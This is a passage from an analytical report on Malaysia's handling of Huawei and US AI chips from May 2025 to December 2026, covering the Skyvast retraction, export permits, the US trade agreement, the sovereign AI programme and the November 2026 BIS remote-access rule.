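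Another possible explanation is that Teo oversold a private launch. Skyvast and Leadyo had their own road map for the 3,000 accelerators, which Teo presented as something Malaysia would do, and MITI called the project private two days later. But she was reading from prepared remarks, so she did not misspeak. The government's part was also larger than MITI's wording suggests. CRN Asia reports that the public and private sectors were each to get half of the project's computing capacity. And if the mistake had been to make a company's venture sound national, her office would naturally have withdrawn that claim. Instead it withdrew the part about Huawei and left MITI to correct the rest a day later.

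Poor coordination between ministries would explain the speech. Three of them dealt with the project in public within six weeks. In April the Digital Ministry announced the agreement between Skyvast and Huawei and named Ascend chips in the text. Its minister, Gobind Singh Deo, said that this and five other agreements would transform e-commerce, logistics and government services, according to Twentytwo13's *Malaysia and China forge AI, cloud tech partnerships*. In May the Communications Ministry launched the result, and MITI, which is responsible for export controls, disowned it. Developing Telecoms' *Malaysia's MITI says govt not involved in AI project* finds the Digital Ministry's role ironic but points out that its announcement came a month before the US guidance. Gobind therefore had less reason for caution than Teo did. Someone in her ministry should have noticed the warning of 13 May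 or asked MITI about it. But poor coordination explains the mistake better than the retraction. Governments leave many uncoordinated speeches uncorrected, so the decision to correct this one within a day needs a further explanation.

Malaysia's wider interests provide that reason. In April the Trump administration had imposed a 24% tariff on Malaysian goods, then cut it to 10% while the two sides negotiated. It was also considering a tariff of at least 25% on imported chips. Malaysia had sold US$16.2 billion worth of chips to the US in 2024, almost a fifth of American semiconductor imports. According to Domino Theory, talks on tariffs and chip export controls had formally opened on 6 May, and a Malaysian delegation was in Washington the week after the retraction. Oracle alone was planning a US$6.5 billion investment with room for up to 131,000 Nvidia chips, more than 40 times Skyvast's target.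 Domino Theory also reads Teo's complaint about "foreign infrastructures" and "cloud dependencies" as a slight on the American companies making such investments.

Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim described the stakes in similar terms on 28 May. He called China "an important neighbor" but stressed that the US was the "number one" investor in Malaysia and took 60% of its electronics exports (Gordon, 2025, *Malaysia's prime minister thinks AI may need to operate independently*). He did not link these interests to the retraction, and no Malaysian official is on record as doing so. All of these interests already existed on the morning of 19 May, so they could have caused the retraction only once someone in the government realised that the speech had put them at risk.

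The government came closest to giving an official reason on 31 July, in a written reply to parliament. An opposition member, Wan Ahmad Fayhsal Wan Ahmad Kamal, had asked about its internal review process for using Huawei chips in AI projects. MITI replied that it was clarifying its position to prevent misinformation and to address "sensitivities surrounding current geopolitical issues", according to Bernama's *Huawei AI Chip Project A Private Sector Initiative, Not Govt Backed*. The mention of misinformation is consistent with a speech that overstated the government's role, and the mention of sensitivities is consistent with the wider interests. Bernama reports no answer about a review process, so it is unclear whether the government had such a process.

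The most plausible account combines several of these. Teo's ministry approved a speech without weighing the US warning, probably because nobody asked MITI. American attention, or merely a call from Bloomberg, then showed the government what the speech might cost. The guidance mattered because it had turned Huawei's chips into a test of loyalty, but the tariff talks and the supply of Nvidia chips gave Malaysia more to lose than any penalty BIS could impose on Skyvast. This is an inference from timing and incentives, and internal papers could overturn it:

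| Explanation | Document that would test it |
|---|---|
| The US guidance deterred Malaysia | Legal advice on the guidance given to Teo's ministry before the retraction, or a dated record of the American complaint |
| Teo oversold a private launch | Drafts of the speech, and any contracts between Skyvast and the government users |
| Ministries failed to coordinate | The list of officials who cleared the speech |
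| Malaysia protected wider interests | Malaysian notes of contacts with US trade officials from 19 to 21 May |

Commentators disagree about why Malaysia retracted the announcement. Domino Theory argues that Malaysia backed away from Huawei because it had access to American chips that it could lose, and takes this as a sign that Trump was right to drop the Diffusion Rule. The Trump officials in Bloomberg's report credit the threat of punishment. CRN Asia hold that the government was trying not to look aligned with either bloc. Domino Theory's explanation fits the timing better than the officials' does, since the threat was in place before the speech and failed to prevent it. CRN Asia's explanation fits MITI's statement well, but a government concerned only with neutrality would not have needed to withdraw the remarks on Huawei so quickly.

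### What became of the project

Nobody outside the project seemed to know whether it would continue. Kamil (2025) wrote on 22 May in *Full-Stack AI Infrastructure Not A Government Initiative, Says MITI* that this was unclear. CRN Asia wrote that "the private initiative proceeds" but cited no order, delivery or statement from Skyvast as evidence. Developing Telecoms raised the possibility that Skyvast might continue with another maker's chips. Law wrote on 11 July that the status of the 3,000 chips was still unknown.

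Limited supply may also have been a problem. Law, citing Bloomberg, reports a senior Trump official's estimate that Huawei could make only 200,000 AI chips in 2025, all for use in China. Skyvast's 3,000 would have been 1.5% of that. But Huawei was then offering the older Ascend 910B to buyers in the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia and Thailand in the low thousands, so it was willing to sell abroad in quantities like Skyvast's.

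MITI's July reply made clear that the government had not forbidden the project. The ministry wrote that companies' choice of AI technology was "not subject to government control". Teo took the same position on 24 November 2025 when discussing Huawei and the second 5G network. In Malay Mail's *Deputy minister* (2025), she said that neither her ministry nor the communications regulator had told the operator, U Mobile, to use Huawei's equipment or to avoid it.

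By early December 2026, there was no public sign that the 3,000 accelerators had arrived or that Skyvast had given up on them. Bloomberg retold the episode in September 2026 but reported nothing new about Skyvast. The eight-chip server remains the only part of the planned hardware known to have been switched on.

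## Malaysia's choices between US and Chinese AI technology since May 2025

Less than eight weeks after disowning Skyvast's project, the Malaysian government began controlling the movement of American AI chips out of the country. In October 2025 it signed a trade agreement promising to follow US export controls. But by September 2026 it was considering Huawei's chips for its own AI system, and two months later the United States named Malaysia among five countries where it saw an unacceptable risk of chips being diverted.

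### The permit for American chips

On 14 July 2025 MITI announced that anyone exporting high-performance American AI chips from Malaysia, or moving them through the country, would immediately need a permit. The Star's *Malaysia tightens export controls on US-origin AI chips* (2025) explains that MITI relied on section 12 of the Strategic Trade Act 2010, a "catch-all" provision for goods that are not on Malaysia's strategic items list. Anyone who knows or reasonably suspects that such goods could be misused must notify the authorities at least 30 days before shipping them.

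Baker McKenzie's *Malaysia introduces new export control directive for advanced AI chips* links the permit to concern that traders were using Malaysia to get around US controls. But the permit's legal basis is narrower, because the directive is meant to restrict chips that may be used in activities relating to weapons of mass destruction, according to Rahmat Lim & Partners' *Malaysia implements export control measures on advanced AI chips* (2025). A dealer selling to a Chinese chatbot developer could argue that no such weapon was involved, although MITI's announcement made no exception for harmless uses. Malaysia still listed the permit as a current measure in *Malaysia #11044 (v.1)*, a July 2026 notification to the World Trade Organization.

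The permit did not restrict Huawei chips entering Malaysia. It also did not stop Chinese companies from using American chips in Malaysian data centres over the internet, which later became the US government's main complaint.

### The trade agreement of October 2025

Anwar and Trump signed the agreement in Kuala Lumpur on 26 October 2025. Its main text, in the American Presidency Project's *Agreement Between the United States of America and Malaysia on Reciprocal Trade* (2025), has four terms that bear on AI chips:

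| Article | Term | Bearing on AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| 5.2(1) | Malaysia aligns with all unilateral US export controls in force and ensures that its companies do not undermine them | Could cover the rules behind the US warning about Ascend chips |
| 5.2(2) | Malaysia cooperates, within its own law, with a view to restricting dealings with companies on the Entity List | Huawei is on the list |
| 5.2(4) | The US may take Malaysia's cooperation into account when administering export controls | Easier licences are possible but not promised |
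| 6.2 | State-owned or state-controlled companies buy on commercial grounds and do not discriminate against US goods | Could apply to a state-linked buyer of chips |

The first of these is a large concession, because MITI had given special weight to multilateral rules in May 2025, and five months later the government agreed to align with unilateral US controls. But Malaysia was to do this "through its domestic regulatory process", so Malaysian companies would have no new duties until the government made its own rules.

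The agreement takes effect 60 days after the two governments notify each other that they have completed their legal procedures, unless they agree on another date. Malaysia had not ratified it by June 2026, according to The Star's *Malaysia-US trade rises 10.1% despite unratified pact, Johari tells Parliament* (2026). Five opposition MPs had sued Anwar and the government over the agreement, and The Star's *Anwar, govt apply to strike out MPs' suit over US tariff deal* (2026) reports that the defendants asked the court to throw the case out. In July the new trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, promised assessments and talks with MPs before any decision on ratification (The Star's *MPs to be engaged before US trade pact ratification, says Johari* (2026)). No ratification was known by 6 December 2026, so the promises on export controls were probably not yet binding.

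But Johari was already relying on the agreement's benefits. Malaysian goods faced a 10% US tariff over forced labour, and Washington was proposing a second over excess production capacity. The US had indicated a range of 18% to 25% for the second tariff (Free Malaysia Today, *Malaysia to seek 19% US tariff ceiling in talks until March 2027*, 2026). Johari told parliament that even the lowest rate would bring the total to 28% (Free Malaysia Today, *US tariff on Malaysian goods could reach 28%, says Johari*, 2026). He argued that the agreement capped the total at 19%.

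The missing ratification weakens that argument, and so does Article 7.4, which leaves both governments free to impose additional tariffs against unfair trade practices. Washington could use it to justify a tariff on excess capacity. Ratification itself may give Malaysia more leverage than the argument does, since the US does not get the export-control promises without it.

### The 2 billion ringgit programme

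The government's own sovereign AI programme has a budget of 2 billion ringgit (about US$494 million). It is meant to keep national data, including sensitive government records and military and intelligence material, inside Malaysia. The government chose Telekom Malaysia, a state-linked telecoms company, as the main operator after a public tender. On 7 September 2026 Bloomberg reported, in the article carried by Deccan Chronicle, that the government was leaning towards Huawei's Ascend 910C for the system. Its anonymous sources did not know how many chips Malaysia would buy.

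The budget gives a rough idea of how many chips Malaysia could buy. It is close to the US$500 million cost of the Taiwanese centre that was to hold about 7,000 Nvidia chips. If Malaysia spent everything on a similar centre at similar prices, it could have more than twice as many chips as Skyvast planned. The real number could be much lower, because some of the money will presumably go on software and staff.

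Anwar has cited the US CLOUD Act as a reason for caution about American suppliers. The act allows American courts to order US technology companies to hand over data even if it is stored abroad. He told students in April 2026 that he did not find the law reasonable, but asked "how does one argue with President Trump?"

This is a good reason not to let an American cloud company run the system, but a much weaker reason to avoid American chips. The Act applies to companies that hold or control data, and Nvidia would have no Malaysian records to hand over after selling processors to Telekom Malaysia, whose current AI computing service already runs on Nvidia chips. TNW's *Malaysia weighs Huawei chips for sovereign AI, Bloomberg reports* concludes that Malaysia is considering Huawei because of "data, not price", but choosing a Malaysian operator solves most of the data problem, whichever chips it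 buys.

Price may therefore matter more than TNW suggests. Semafor points to Huawei's steep discounts during a global memory shortage that could last through 2030. Huawei's chips still trail Nvidia's by a wide margin, however. A chip with half the performance has to cost well under half as much to be competitive, because the buyer needs twice as many and also pays for the extra electricity, networking and space. Neither Huawei's offer nor the planned workload is public, so we can't tell which option is cheaper. Familiarity would also favour Huawei, since Telekom Malaysia is already a partner and uses Huawei technology in its cloud.

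American officials told their Malaysian counterparts that they were worried about Huawei hardware handling intelligence, including material from foreign governments. Software updates and maintenance visits can give a supplier access to data it does not own. Telekom Malaysia could reduce this risk by isolating the system and checking every update itself. But if the US did not trust those precautions, it could share less intelligence that might end up on the system.

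Some in the Trump administration also complained that American companies had too little opportunity to compete. The Malaysian government was discussing another tender in which Nvidia, and presumably its American rival AMD, could compete more directly. Officials from Malaysia's national security council were due in Washington later in September to discuss the matter.

One person familiar with the government's thinking told Bloomberg that it regarded the choice as purely commercial. That is hard to reconcile with a programme for military secrets, but the claim could be useful if the trade agreement took effect, because Article 6.2 requires state-controlled companies to buy on commercial grounds. A second tender would make the claim more convincing, even if Huawei won.

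Wang (2026) reported on 8 September in *Malaysia weighs Huawei Ascend 910C for MYR2 billion sovereign AI cloud* that Malaysia had not announced a supplier. By 6 December 2026, Malaysia had still not announced a decision. No results of the Washington talks had been published, and there was no sign that the second tender had opened.

### How this differs from May 2025

| | May 2025 | September 2026 |
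|---|---|---|
| Buyer | Skyvast, a private company | The government, with Telekom Malaysia as operator |
| Chip | Ascend, model not specified | Ascend 910C |
| Public commitment | A deputy minister's speech, partly withdrawn the next day | None; anonymous sources only |
| What Washington could offer | Lower tariffs and easier access to Nvidia chips | The same, plus packages of American AI technology with possible US financing |
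| What Washington could threaten | Penalties under GP10, higher tariffs and new chip controls | The same, plus less sharing of intelligence |

The change of buyer from Skyvast to Telekom Malaysia makes the threat of being put on the US Entity List more serious for Malaysia, but also harder for the US to carry out. The US could have listed Skyvast with little harm to diplomatic relations. Listing Telekom Malaysia would cut off a major operator from American technology and damage relations with a country where Nvidia, Microsoft and Oracle do a lot of business.

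The choice of the Ascend 910C makes a legal defence harder, because BIS named that chip in its May 2025 guidance and neither the government nor its operator could plausibly claim ignorance. Huawei's newer Ascend 950 was still in limited production.

No minister is on record as backing Huawei's 910C, and the Prime Minister's Office and the Digital Ministry did not respond to Bloomberg. TNW therefore goes too far in arguing that the government is no longer distancing itself from Huawei. Anwar could still choose Nvidia without retracting anything, an option Teo no longer had after her speech.

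The closest parallel is Egypt, where Huawei is bidding to build an AI data centre for the government and the Trump administration has been preparing a counterbid. A country can evidently get a better American offer by seriously considering Huawei's, and Malaysia may be hoping for the same. But Malaysia has more to lose than Egypt if the tactic fails, because American companies have built much of its data-centre industry.

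### The US rule of November 2026

BIS released *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* on 15 November 2026, and it took effect four days later. According to BIS, the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule. It mainly targeted a gap in the older controls, which required a Chinese company to have a US licence to obtain advanced American chips anywhere in the world but let it rent time on chips that someone else owned.

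Press reports linked ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, to 36,000 Nvidia B200 chips in Malaysia. Malaysia's export permit requirement could not affect such an arrangement because the chips never had to leave the country.

Under the new rule, an exporter needs a licence if it knows its chips are going to a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. Morrison Foerster gives the threshold as 12 million points of total processing performance. Operators must add up the computing power they provide across linked data centres. The threshold is about 760 high-end chips, according to Perkins Coie's conversion for BIS's earlier AI Diffusion Rule, which used the same measure. ByteDance's reported 36,000 B200 chips would be at least 47 times the threshold, and probably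 far more, because the B200 is more powerful than the chips used in that conversion.

BIS exempts "commercial recommender systems", such as those that online shops and social media companies use. ByteDance could therefore still use American chips to choose videos for TikTok's users, but not to train a large language model above the threshold unless the data centre had a licence. BIS makes exporters and data centres do much of the work of checking which of these the chips are used for.

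The control also applies if a data centre takes on Chinese customers after it has received the chips. Data centres that already served such customers above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or face future export restrictions. BIS also makes claims about the legal status of earlier arrangements of this kind, so operators may face questions about past business, though Morrison Foerster considers those claims contestable.

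Under a separate requirement, exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to Malaysia, Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the customers are. If the recipient is an American company or has an American parent, the exporter doesn't need a licence but has to file reports. Microsoft can therefore bring chips into Malaysia more easily than a Malaysian company can.

This is awkward for the sovereign AI programme because Telekom Malaysia would now need a US licence for Nvidia chips, while an American cloud company would not. The easier route to American chips is therefore through the companies that Anwar distrusts because of the CLOUD Act. The US government could offer a quick licence if Malaysia dropped Huawei. Refusing or delaying a licence would strengthen the case for Huawei's 910C chip.

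BIS also warned that governments that tolerate evasion of the rule could face import restrictions, further licence requirements and a lower status in the export-control system. It said the foreign companies and people involved could be added to the Entity List.

### Malaysia's response

The Malaysian government began to react before the rule came out. On 12 November it said it was considering a law to oversee data centres and their use of high-performance chips, according to a Reuters report cited in *美, 동남아 데이터센터 정조준…중국 AI 반도체 우회 사용 차단* (박, 2026). The same article quotes Ong Kian Ming, the former deputy trade minister, as warning that the American measures would reduce demand for AI computing in Southeast Asia's data centres, and that Malaysia was especially exposed.

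In an interview published on 24 November, Anwar said it was fair for Washington to forbid American companies to export to China, and that Malaysia would monitor whether they complied (The Straits Times, *US chip curbs will not impact Malaysia's China ties*, 2026). But he said Malaysia would still work with Chinese companies. He denied tilting towards China, although he found Beijing generally easier to deal with. He also said foreign investors who wanted the government's help in protecting their supply chains would have to pay for it.

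He was more specific in parliament on 1 December, saying Malaysia would accept a US condition that American companies export the chips they make in Malaysia only to the United States. It would not agree to anything that stopped Chinese or other foreign companies from investing in Malaysia and making chips there for their own markets. The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026) reports that he had told Trump this in Manila, and had also informed the secretary of state, Marco Rubio, and the trade representative, Jamieson Greer. He said Malaysia had "no other choice" if it wanted to advance its electronics industry, and mentioned a US$15 billion Google project.

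This position doesn't match the November rule very well. BIS's summary of the rule includes no requirement to send Malaysian-made chips only to the US and no ban on Chinese investment in Malaysia. Anwar may have been describing a separate demand from the trade talks, or he may have confused making chips with using them. He did not say whether Malaysia will help stop Malaysian-owned operators from renting American chips to Chinese customers, which is the question that matters most to data centres.

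The Straits Times' *Malaysian PM Anwar wants ministers to assess impact of US chip restrictions* (2026) links to a report that Malaysia had asked the US for a list of Nvidia's chip buyers to help it enforce the curbs. On 6 December Anwar said that talks with the US were continuing and that he had told Johari and the second finance minister, Ameer Hamzah, to ask chipmakers about the effects. He said the restrictions could affect tens of thousands of workers. He had also discussed them with Singapore's prime minister and wanted Southeast Asian countries to take a common position.

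### Hedging or exposure

Hedging means keeping useful ties with two rival powers instead of aligning with either. On a favourable reading, Malaysia has done this well. It gave Washington a permit system and a signed agreement without having to give up Huawei. Trade with the US grew by 10.1% in the first four months of 2026 even though the agreement was unratified, and Google was still investing. Anwar said China had raised no concerns about Malaysia's technology arrangements with the US. The prospect of a Huawei contract may also get Malaysia better terms from Nvidia or the US government.

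The less favourable reading is that Malaysia has become more exposed to both powers. Its permit and the agreement it signed did not keep it off the list of five countries or prevent the threat of a 28% tariff. Its data centres depend on American chips, and many may also depend on Chinese customers, so an American rule about those customers can harm both their chip supply and their business. If Malaysia openly rejected Huawei because of US pressure, China could repeat the legal threats it made in May 2025 or invest less.

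The favourable reading fits the record better up to November 2026. Until then, Malaysia could satisfy each side with steps that did little to harm its relations with the other. The permit did not restrict Chinese customers, the trade agreement was not in force, and nobody had signed a contract for the 910C. The November rule makes that harder. Data centres with large Chinese customers must obtain a licence or cut back the service by February, or risk losing future supplies of American chips, whatever position Anwar takes in the talks.
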